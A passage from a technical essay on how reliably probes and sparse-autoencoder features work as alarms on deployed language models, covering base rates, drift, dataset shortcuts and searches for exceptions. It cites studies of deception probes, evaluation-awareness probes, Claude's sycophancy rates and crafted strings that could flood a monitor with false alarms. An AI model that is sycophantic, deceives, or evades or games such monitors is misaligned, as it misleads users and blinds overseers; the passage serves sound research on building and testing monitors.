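The calculation above assumed values for $s$ and $f$. An operator would usually measure them on inputs that are easier to obtain than live traffic, but a Google DeepMind study shows that such measurements can transfer badly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on inputs closer to real use, including prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens.

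A probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed nearly all attacks in long prompts, because the surrounding code lowered the average. Some probes that used the highest token score caught these attacks but also flagged a large share of ordinary long prompts, in one case most of them. These probes had low false-positive rates on short prompts, so testing only on short prompts would not have revealed the problem.

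Better probe designs helped. One averaged scores within windows of ten tokens and took the highest average, and it did reasonably well on long prompts despite having none in its training data. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but training cost 22 times as much. No design was best on every kind of input, and conversations over several turns remained difficult. The team also used a language model to decide cases where the probe's score was inconclusive. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

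When setting thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. This weighting makes one missed attack count as much as about 1,000 false alarms if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and about 100,000 if one in a million is. An operator who knows how common attacks are can instead decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional attack detected, and derive the weights from that.

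### Labels written from a million chats

Unlike a probe, which has a fixed target, an SAE feature has a label that may itself fail on new text. Jiang and colleagues tested this with SAEs for two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. To the best of their knowledge, the interpretability company Goodfire had trained both SAEs on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. The labels were also based on these conversations.

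The models processed 1,000 documents from each of three sources: GPT-5's replies to users' prompts, the Pile, and abstracts of biology papers on arXiv. For each source, 100 features were drawn from those that fired in more than 10% of the documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each document fitted each feature's label, and the F1 score measured how well its judgements matched the feature's firings.

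With the original chat-based labels, the 70B model's F1 scores had a similar distribution on all three sources. The 8B model's scores were also stable, but more spread out. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the features are "fairly robust" to a change of domain.

They then wrote new labels for each source, based on ten documents in which the feature fired and ten in which it did not:

| Source | Median F1 with new labels, 70B compared with 8B |
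|---|---|
| GPT-5 replies | Clearly higher |
| The Pile | About the same |
| Biology abstracts | About the same |

The larger model therefore helped only on text similar to the SAE's training data. A separate test used the features to search for documents with a given property. Relabeling the features using text from the Pile and LMSYS-Chat-1M improved the results on document collections similar to those two datasets.

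This stability is encouraging for anyone who has only chat-based labels, but it is weak evidence about how well features work as alarms. A feature that fires in over 10% of documents is hundreds of times as common as the signs of suicidal thoughts in OpenAI's figures, and a high F1 is much easier to reach at that prevalence. The team also drew the features separately for each source, so the samples can differ. Although the distributions are similar, an individual feature could have a good label on chats and a bad one on abstracts. A direct test would measure sensitivity and false-positive rates for the same features on each of the three sources.

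The labels most relevant to an operator may also be missing. The 70B SAE has 65,536 features, but Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521. They suggest that this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful features.

### Traffic that outsiders cannot see

Privacy is only a small obstacle for an operator studying live traffic, because the operator can measure firing rates automatically and arrange a small, authorised review of alarms. Outside researchers have to rely on imperfect substitutes for that traffic.

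In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude without seeing any of them. The groups wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the groups received only categories and counts. Such a programme could measure how common a kind of conversation is, but not how often a component fires. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the real conversations. Researchers who test a component's label only on WildChat similarly risk choosing one that is misleading on deployed traffic.

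Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes two further problems. To protect privacy, the system drops any category with too few conversations or users, so a rare concept can disappear from the results. And a question that requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation makes problems look more common than they are.

Developers' own samples are also incomplete. The pilot left out business customers and people who use Claude through its API. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's report on how people use ChatGPT excluded similar customers, along with users under 18 and banned accounts. Estimates of how common misuse is are probably too low if they leave out banned accounts.

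Simulated traffic can reproduce the format of real use. Kramár and colleagues made long prompts by attaching public code repositories to users' coding requests, after removing personal information. Such prompts are good for measuring how length affects the false-positive rate, but the designers decide how common each kind of request is. Outsiders can take $s$ and $f$ from simulated or public conversations and the prevalence from a developer's report, if the definitions and units match. They should calculate the PPV for a range of these values.

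### Filters and rare cases

Live traffic also depends on the safeguards already in place. In September 2025, OpenAI said it was beginning to route some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Suppose routing removes 400 of the 500 relevant messages per million from the original model's traffic and hardly any others. The PPV of a feature in that model drops from 31% to 8%, even though the feature hasn't changed. The 8% is correct while the routing continues, but it can't be used to predict what would happen without routing, and the small number of remaining cases doesn't show that routing is unnecessary.

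Traffic, like web text, contains few examples of a rare concept. This makes sensitivity hard to measure but is much less of a problem for the PPV. The firing rate also gives an upper limit on the false-positive rate $f$ without anyone reading a message, since $f$ cannot exceed the firing rate divided by $1-p$. For a rare concept, this limit is almost the same as the firing rate, so a feature that fires on 1,450 of every million messages has a false-positive rate of at most about 0.00145.

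On a large service, even rare cases are numerous. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, and 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000 people. These users are hard to find, and a sample chosen with one detector will tend to miss whatever that detector misses. OpenAI supplements its measurements of real traffic with difficult test conversations, and notes that error rates on those conversations do not represent average traffic.

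### Noticing drift

A PPV measured in one month may be wrong in the next, because both the users and the model change. Jiang and colleagues compared the replies of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, to the same kinds of general chat prompts. Each generation gave more nuanced explanations that acknowledged trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onwards the models began to offer personalised follow-ups. Jiang and colleagues ran all the replies through one fixed Llama model, so only the text changed. If an operator reads components inside the deployed model, an update changes the components too, and the operator has to measure every rate again.

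An alarm for a bad behavior can become less reliable when the model improves. Anthropic found sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationship guidance. In later stress tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often on this topic as its predecessor. If the same reduction holds in ordinary use, the PPV of a sycophancy feature with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 would fall from 86% to 72% because sycophancy is rarer.

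The number of alarms is the easiest sign of drift to monitor, but it does not identify the cause. Suppose alarms for suicidal thoughts rise from 1,450 to 1,900 per million messages. The prevalence may have doubled to 0.1%, which would make the PPV 47%, or the false-positive rate may have risen from 0.001 to 0.00145, which would make it 24%. Reading 100 randomly chosen alarms is usually enough to tell which happened.

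A fall in alarms is harder to interpret, because halving the feature's sensitivity changes the number of alarms and the PPV much as halving the prevalence would. The operator cannot tell the two apart by reading alarms, so they also need to run a fixed set of known examples through the system after each update, and add new examples as users' language changes.

Jiang and colleagues' method of comparing datasets can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for. It calculates the share of documents in which each feature fires and lists the features whose shares differ most. An operator could use it to compare one month's traffic with another's. But Jiang and colleagues considered only differences of more than three percentage points, a cutoff that would exclude a tenfold rise in a sensitive topic from 0.05% to 0.5% of messages. For rare concepts, an operator should compare the ratio of the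 two shares and check that each share is based on enough firings to rule out chance.

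## Measuring selectivity on test sets built for the purpose

Two hundred passages that mention tax evasion are enough to estimate a feature's sensitivity fairly well. If the invented tax feature fires on 180 of them, its sensitivity on such passages is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 94%. Someone would have to read about two million passages of random web text to find 200 of these, because only one in 10,000 mentions tax evasion. A researcher can write them or collect them from court reports much faster.

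A curated set also lets a researcher hold other properties fixed. In a matched pair, one text contains the concept, the other lacks it, and they otherwise differ as little as possible. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses a public collection that pairs toxic sentences with detoxified versions. If a feature fires on the toxic sentences but not on their detoxified versions, the topic is unlikely to be the reason.

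A curated set can't show how common a concept is, because its makers chose how often the concept appears. It also provides little evidence about false positives. Suppose the tax feature doesn't fire on any of the 200 passages without the concept. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be 1.5%, which on web text would mean a PPV of 0.6%. More passages would narrow the range, but only for the kinds of passage that the makers thought to include. For example, if the feature fires on recipes, a set without recipes won't show this, however many passages about tax are added.

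### The contrast and the near misses

Each step in building a set guards against a particular error.

| Step | Error it prevents | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the contrast | The set tests a neighbouring concept | The feature fails on inputs where the two concepts come apart |
| Write near-miss negatives | The negatives are too easy | The feature has few false positives on the set and many on related topics elsewhere |
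| Match length, topic and format | Something that accompanies the concept makes the feature fire | That property alone predicts which inputs contain the concept |
| Split by source | The score reflects where the texts came from | The score drops on a source that played no part in selection or training |
| Separate discovery and test items | The feature fits the chosen items by luck | The score drops on new items |

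Research on deception shows why the contrast comes first. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes. Some developers presented theirs as deception probes but had often, in effect, trained them to detect lies. A true but misleading answer is deceptive without being a lie. If every deceptive text in a set contains a false statement, a component that responds only to falsehood can get a perfect score.

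The positives can also be too narrow. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all. The English set was good evidence that the feature responds to the English phrase, but not that it responds to the concept of a living room.

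Negatives are too easy to tell from positives when the two come from different populations. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a medical test in two populations, each with a disease prevalence of 20%. In the first, people's true values formed a single cluster, with many near the diagnostic cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. Sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99% in the second, where the values formed two separate clusters, as they might if a study took its patients from a hospital and its controls from the community.

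For the tax feature, near misses include legal avoidance, late filing and benefit fraud. The feature's false positives on web text or live traffic are another good source of near misses, because they include cases the researcher did not think of. A test set with many of these false positives will exaggerate the overall false-positive rate unless the researcher reports the rate on them separately.

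Difficult items are also harder to label correctly. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels in CoLA, an established set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. Some of the sentences the feature seemed to get wrong were therefore probably mislabeled.

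### Matching length, topic and format

In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. It fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The team was reading activations at the last token, which was more often a full stop in the AI-written texts and a space in the human ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports the same problem with features that researchers had selected by contrasting reasoning text with other text, many of which responded to wording that is common in reasoning.

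One remedy is to include every combination of the concept and the property that might be confused with it. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to show whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and casual user requests, which also differ in layout. Devbunova added test items in a conversational format and had a language model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions. The benchmark questions were originally much longer than the requests, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova sorted both into 30 length bands and drew equal numbers from each.

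| Prompts | Called a test by the usual probe | Called a test by a probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0% | 100% |
| Casual user requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was nearly perfect on the two groups it was trained on and almost entirely wrong on the other two. Rewriting requests in a formal tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. But rewriting can introduce artefacts. Some rewritten questions included answers, and before Devbunova removed these, the usual probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

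The second probe's success is harder to interpret because both groups of user requests came from one collection, ShareGPT, while the test items came from others. The probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter, and testing it on more prompts from the same collections could not rule that out.

### Splitting by source

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, each representing a different type of reasoning. A probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and another probe identified the benchmark equally well. The team then subtracted from the activations whatever could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about chance, and they concluded that format entirely explained the original result.

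That conclusion is too strong. Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so subtracting the benchmark also subtracts the type of reasoning. This design can't separate the two, so the experiment leaves open whether the model represents types of reasoning. The paper's practical advice still holds, which is to train a second probe to predict the source and to be suspicious if it does as well as the first. To separate concept from source, a test set needs several sources for each class, and preferably both classes within each source.

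Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the source can matter. The study pooled 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious (attempts to misuse or manipulate a language model). Fomin trained classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996. This method divides the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests each part with a classifier trained on the other four, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. When Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUC was 0.912, meaning that a random harmless prompt scored higher than a random malicious one 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

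One dataset in the benchmark consists of harmless emails from the company Enron, so every flag on it is a false positive. The classifier flagged 0.8% of a test sample when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% of the emails when it did not. The second figure is the better guide to how the classifier would treat a kind of harmless text that nobody had thought to include in its training data.

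Activations carry a lot of information about which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier that read SAE features identified the dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the baseline.

Holding out a dataset is a weaker test if a similar one remains in training. Fomin's benchmark has two datasets of harmful requests. Accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin held out one at a time, but 44.6% when neither was in training. Some harmless prompts also appeared in more than one dataset. Researchers may therefore need to treat related datasets as a single source and remove duplicate prompts.

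### The retention score

To find which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared a classifier's weights before and after removing each dataset. Let $w_j$ be the weight on feature $j$ when the classifier learns from all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The retention score is the smallest ratio between them:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

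A score near 1 means that removing any single dataset barely changes the weight. A score near 0 means that removing one of them nearly eliminates the weight, and a negative score means that removing one changes the weight's sign.

Suppose a classifier learns from news articles, court records and forum posts to recognise texts about tax evasion. The news and forum collections contain both classes, but all the court records are about tax evasion.

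| Feature | All data | Without news | Without court records | Without forum posts | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden income | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| Court case numbers | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.13 |

Case numbers predict tax evasion only because of how the set was assembled. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts in Llama 3.1 8B and 22 (44%) in Gemma 3 27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For the Llama model, the share is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

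Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. Someone who compared only the pooled firing rates would have accepted these six as selective.

The score measures a feature's weight in a classifier, which is only indirect evidence of what makes the feature fire. If two features fire on mostly the same prompts, removing a dataset can shift weight from one to the other even if neither is tied to that dataset. Taking the minimum also means that each added dataset gives a feature another chance to fail. For a claim about a single component, it is simpler to report the component's sensitivity and false-positive rate on each dataset.

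The shortcuts also don't explain the drop in AUC. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama classifier, its average AUC on datasets with both classes fell only from 0.867 to 0.866 because other features compensated, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop.

### Datasets with only one class

Six of Fomin's datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. Any property that identifies one of these datasets therefore also reveals the class, as the case numbers did. A critic could attribute the drop in performance to an unusually bad benchmark and argue that a set with both classes in every dataset would not have this problem.

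Fomin replies that the drop persists on datasets with both classes. On five of them, accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points when the dataset was held out. Including a sixth dataset, which is 95% malicious, would have raised the average to 41.1 points. The five-dataset result is good evidence that single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop. It would be stronger if the classifier had also been trained only on mixed datasets, but Fomin doesn't make clear whether it was. The 12.5-point drop is in accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with the 8.4-point difference in AUC.

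The reply is weaker for the shortcut features, because most of the 14 in Llama depended on single-class datasets. A benchmark made only of mixed datasets might well have produced a figure below 28%.

### Choosing and testing on the same items

An SAE has thousands of features, so on a small test set some will match the concept by chance. Statisticians use the term "double dipping" for selecting a question and answering it with the same data. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces concern about the practice to at least the 1940s and quotes the statistician Leo Breiman calling it "a quiet scandal".

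Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, looked for features related to paradox and contradiction in Gemma 3 4B, using 85 prompts and an SAE with 16,384 features. For each of four classes of prompt, Lee selected two features that were most active on that class relative to the others. The two for paradox had these firing rates:

| Feature | Paradox (32 prompts) | Coherent (17), contradiction (24) and underdetermined (12) |
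|---|---|---|
| 753 | 9% | 0% in each |
| 1105 | 25% | 6% to 8% in each |

Feature 753 has a PPV of 100% on this set, but it fired only three times. If a feature fired on three of the 85 prompts at random, all three would be paradoxes about 5% of the time. So if 100 features each fired on exactly three prompts by chance, about five of them would have a PPV of 100%. The prompts are also not independent, because the 32 paradox prompts are eight cases in four wordings each. All three firings could be on the same case.

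Lee calls the features candidates, notes that the same 85 prompts were used to select and display them, and warns that a few surface patterns can produce high specificity. Lee recommends testing the features on a much larger independent corpus, and reading the texts that activate them most before labeling the features.

Splitting the 85 prompts at random would not have been enough, because different wordings of the same case would have ended up on both sides. In a separate experiment, where probes had to recognise coherent statements, Lee kept all versions of a case together. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) used a stricter split, with 12 features chosen on 128 pairs of sentences about singular and plural nouns and tested on 128 other pairs that shared no word forms with the first. For a second SAE, the researchers wrote a new list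 of test nouns that avoided the words in all the earlier sets.

### Carrying the result to another population

Suppose a curated set has 200 messages that mention tax evasion and 200 that don't, and the feature fires on 180 of the first group and 4 of the second. Its PPV on the set is 98%. To estimate its PPV in a finance assistant where 1% of messages mention tax evasion, a researcher can weight the messages by class. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) defines each weight as the class's share of the target population divided by its share of the test set. Here the weights are 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 for messages with the concept and 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 for the others. The correct firings then count for 3.6 and the false ones for 7.9, so the PPV is about 31%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, but the weights also work for F1, correlation and other scores.

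The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only four false positives. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the PPV could be anywhere from 15% to 62%. Adding negatives would improve the estimate most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for dividing a fixed labelling budget between positives and negatives when estimating how common something is. With the finance assistant's original rates (a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.001), the rule gives about ten negatives for each positive instead of equal numbers.

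Their simulations also confirm that sensitivity and specificity carry over when only the prevalence changes, but the PPV does not. In practice, the error rates often change too, because the kinds of input change. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for correcting such a change by reweighting: similar inputs must have the same labels in both populations, and the original set must cover the inputs found in the target population. Curated sets often fail the second condition. Suppose 5% of the finance assistant's messages contain pasted invoices, none of which mention tax evasion, and the feature fires on a tenth of them. If the rates for all other messages stay the same, the PPV falls from 90% to 60%. Reweighting a curated set that has no invoices cannot account for these false positives.

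Sampling from the target population avoids this problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. The system samples popular and risky posts more often, but it gives every post some chance of selection and then corrects for the unequal chances. This correction is impossible for a hand-picked set, because its items had no known chance of selection. The team also measures its labelling errors on posts sampled in the same way, since a set chosen for convenience would misstate the error rates if riskier posts are harder to judge.

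Someone who can run the feature on the target population but can't read the messages can take only the sensitivity from the curated set. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the firing rate, so the PPV is $sp$ divided by the firing rate they measure. In the invoice example, the feature fires on about 1.5% of messages. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a prevalence of 1%, this gives a PPV of 60%, even though the curated set contains no invoices. This calculation assumes that the sensitivity is the same in the target population. If users mention tax evasion less openly than the people who wrote the test messages, and the feature catches only half of the real mentions, the PPV at the same firing rate is about 33%.

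## Using generated and searched inputs to look for exceptions

A curated test set contains only the kinds of input its makers thought to include. If none of them thinks of computer games, the set won't show that the hypothetical tax evasion feature fires on guides to a game where players hide gold from a tax collector. Researchers look for such exceptions by searching a large pool of existing text, having a language model write new texts, or running an algorithm that constructs an input to maximise the activation.

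### Searching a pool of existing text

A search for false firings has three steps:

1. Run the pool through the model and keep every text on which the component fires.
2. Use a keyword filter or a language model to remove the texts that fit the label.
3. Read the rest and confirm that the concept really is absent.

To find misses, a researcher collects texts that seem to contain the concept, runs them through the model, and reads the ones on which the component does not activate.

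A single confirmed false firing refutes the claim that the feature fires only on tax evasion, but it doesn't refute a claim about how often the feature's firings are correct. Suppose the pool is ten million messages to the finance assistant, 1% of which mention tax evasion. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.001, the feature fires correctly on 90,000 messages and falsely on 9,900. The PPV, the share of firings that are correct, is about 90% despite those 9,900 exceptions.

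The third step matters because the filter's mistakes end up among the exceptions. If a language model misjudges 5% of the messages on which the feature fires, it will pass on 9,405 real exceptions together with 4,500 messages that do mention tax evasion, so about a third of the apparent exceptions will be false.

The number of exceptions a researcher has collected doesn't measure how common they are, because it depends on how long the search went on. Suppose a language model writes 10,000 variations on the game guide, and the feature fires on all of them. If one message in a million is such a guide, guides account for ten of the false firings in the pool. If the assistant becomes popular with players and the share rises to one in a thousand, guides add about 10,000 false firings and the PPV falls to 82%, even though the set of generated guides hasn't changed.

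Hardly any component fires only on one concept, so finding an exception is less informative than learning what the exceptions have in common. That still leaves open whether to widen the label or count the exceptions as errors (the disjunction problem again).

### Having a language model write the tests

A pool contains only what people happened to write, whereas a language model can write a text to test a particular prediction. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a system in which GPT-5 proposes and tests labels for SAE features:

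1. It reads the ten texts with the highest activations and proposes four labels.
2. For each label, it writes a text on which the feature should fire if the label is right.
3. The system runs the text through the model under study and records the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts, rejects or refines the label, or writes another test.

Neuronpedia's label for one feature in Qwen3-4B was English negative contractions with "n't". The system tested "won't" and "don't", and the activation was zero both times. The feature did activate on "can't", so the system narrowed the label to that word. For another feature, whose label was about synchronisation in computer code, the system tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door." The feature did not activate, which supports the label by ruling out one plausible exception.

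He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, used tests like these to train a model that writes labels. For each feature, the model proposes several labels, a second language model writes texts from each one, and the label's score is the highest activation on any of its texts. Training then favours labels with high scores. In two of their examples, the original labels failed completely:

| Feature | Label | Activation on a text written from the label | Highest activation recorded by Neuronpedia |
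|---|---|---|---|
| 1943, Gemma 2 9B | Coding syntax, web development or programming instructions | 0 | 80.6 |
| 1943, Gemma 2 9B | The Dart programming language and some of its libraries | 135.5 | 80.6 |
| 31936, Llama 3.1 8B | Third-person singular verbs ending in "-s" | 0 | 3.0 |
| 31936, Llama 3.1 8B | Film titles containing "Hates" | 12.4 | 3.0 |

The text for the first label, about adding a button to a web page, produced zero activation, so the feature does not fire on everything that label covers. The high activation for the Dart label shows that the label describes something that makes the feature fire, but the feature may also fire on other things. A label scored by its best text can score well by describing one reliable trigger, even if it misses others. A researcher who adopts such a label still has to search for inputs that it doesn't cover but that make the feature fire.

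*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* describes a search for text without reasoning that activates a feature and for reasoning that does not. The researchers tested features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They first inserted a few of the tokens on which each feature was most active into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrased passages of reasoning so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated it.

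No feature passed all the tests. This is strong evidence that none of these features responds to reasoning itself, whatever the wording. They may still be good indicators of reasoning in ordinary text, where reasoning and its usual wording often occur together.

### Writing similar texts without a label

When a feature does not fire on a text written from its label, the label may be too broad or the feature may be unreliable. To separate these explanations, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generated texts from examples instead of the label. They collected 15 short passages on which a feature fired, including the ten on which it fired most strongly, and asked a small version of GPT-4.1 to write ten more like them. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts on which it fired. In early trials, they also gave the language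 model an automatically generated description of the feature, but the resulting texts were less likely to make the feature fire, apparently because some of the descriptions were too general.

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and analysed 2,061 of them. Most had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of automatic labels, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Each sensitivity score is based on only ten texts, so a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time if the texts were independent. Chance may therefore explain some of the 82 low scores, but it is very unlikely to explain the 23 lowest.

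The language model might have written poor imitations, so the team ran a blind comparison. Human annotators saw several real examples for a feature and rated how similar one further text was to them. They judged 79% of the 62 generated texts on which the feature had failed to fire "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of the 24 corpus texts on which it did fire. The samples were small, but they give little reason to think that poor imitations explain the failures to fire.

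The filtering is a bigger limitation. The team excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, which removes any feature that fires less than about once in 130,000 tokens. They also cut each example down to about 20 tokens and excluded features that then fired on fewer than 90% of their own examples. This may remove features that depend on a longer context. Together, the two filters eliminated nearly 80% of the sample, so the results describe common features with simple triggers.

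These sensitivities are real rates, unlike a collection of exceptions, because the language model wrote the texts before anyone knew whether the feature would fire. But they are measured on texts the model wrote by imitating mostly strong examples, and sensitivity to natural mentions of the same concept could well be lower.

The method is still useful for comparing SAEs. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. For example, a mathematics feature might not activate on algebra because a narrower algebra feature activates instead.

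### Constructing an input that maximises the activation

People and language models mostly write texts that make sense. An optimisation algorithm can also search through nonsensical text, so it can find inputs that nobody would think to try.

This technique, called activation maximisation or feature visualisation, comes from research on vision. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the basic procedure. The algorithm starts with a random image $x_0$, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation $a$, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

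$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

$\epsilon$ sets the size of each step. After many steps, the image activates the unit strongly. The result may separate things that usually appear together, which is an advantage over searching a collection of photographs. If a unit fires on a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

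Optimising an image to activate a unit often produces noise. One image optimised for a network's "bell pepper" unit activated it strongly, but people could not recognise anything in it. Researchers therefore added penalties for unnatural properties, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or searched only among images that a second network trained to imitate photographs could produce. Even a recognisable image may not show what is distinctive about a unit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimised for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike.

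*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether optimised images help people predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw reference images for a unit and chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with optimised references and 92% with natural ones; chance was 50%. The second experiment had 23 participants and included trials with only one reference image. On those trials, accuracy was about 65% with an optimised image and 73% with a natural one.

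Natural references may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were also natural. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how networks behave on natural inputs. That is reasonable if it is the aim, but the experiment could not show whether optimised images reveal more about behaviour on other inputs. The task was also easier than predicting a unit's response to a typical photograph, because the two photographs in each test came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, later found that a standard vision network processed optimised images very differently from natural ones through most of its layers. They recommended using optimised images to explore ideas about a unit, not to confirm them.

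Researchers have since adapted the technique to language models. Text can't change gradually, because there is no token halfway between "tax" and "gold". A common method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, swaps one token at a time:

1. Start with a short random text.
2. Use the gradient to estimate, for each position, which replacement tokens would raise the activation most.
3. Try a sample of the promising replacements and measure the actual activation for each.
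4. Keep the best text and repeat.

These searches often get stuck on a text that no single swap improves. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, ran an extended version of the method 60 times on one neuron in the model Pythia-12B, from different random starts. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. So a search that finds no input that makes a component fire when, according to its label, it shouldn't is weak evidence that no such input exists.

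Maximising the activation is also an inefficient way to look for exceptions. Thompson and colleagues found that almost all of their neuron's activations above 5 came from phrases related to examples, such as "for example" or "i.e.", but many other prompts produced activations up to 5. An algorithm that looks for the highest activation will therefore tend to confirm the label "example phrases" and miss the exceptions at lower activations.

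A researcher can avoid this by rejecting texts that contain the concept named in the label. Thompson and colleagues did something similar when they searched for texts after which the model would predict the word "dog". They rejected every text containing "dog", because otherwise the algorithm often just repeated the word. For the tax feature, a researcher could reject any text that mentions tax evasion and accept the first remaining one that makes the feature fire.

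### Whether unnatural inputs count

Suppose such a search finds a string of punctuation and word fragments on which the tax feature fires. One view is that the string reveals something about what the feature computes, because the same weights determine its response to the string and to a newspaper article. On this view, a description of the computation should cover both. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) adds that a constructed input causes the activation, whereas a pattern in a fixed corpus may be a coincidence.

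The opposing view is that the response to the string is a by-product, because nothing like the string occurred in the training text. SAE features are particularly prone to such by-products because their directions are not at right angles, which Cardoso and colleagues note can make features interfere with one another, especially on inputs that produce weak activations. The tax feature might therefore fire slightly on the string because of several other features unrelated to tax.

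Which view is right depends on the claim. The string refutes the claim that the feature never fires without tax evasion. It is also a practical problem if people want to flood an alarm with false positives, since they can send the string on purpose. But it is hardly evidence against the claim that training shaped the feature to respond to tax evasion, and it has no effect on the PPV in a product where nobody sends such strings. (A text of an unfamiliar kind that does occur naturally is a different matter.)

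### Searching for natural-looking exceptions

A compromise is to search only among inputs that look natural. The method of Thompson and colleagues gives each text $t$ the score

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

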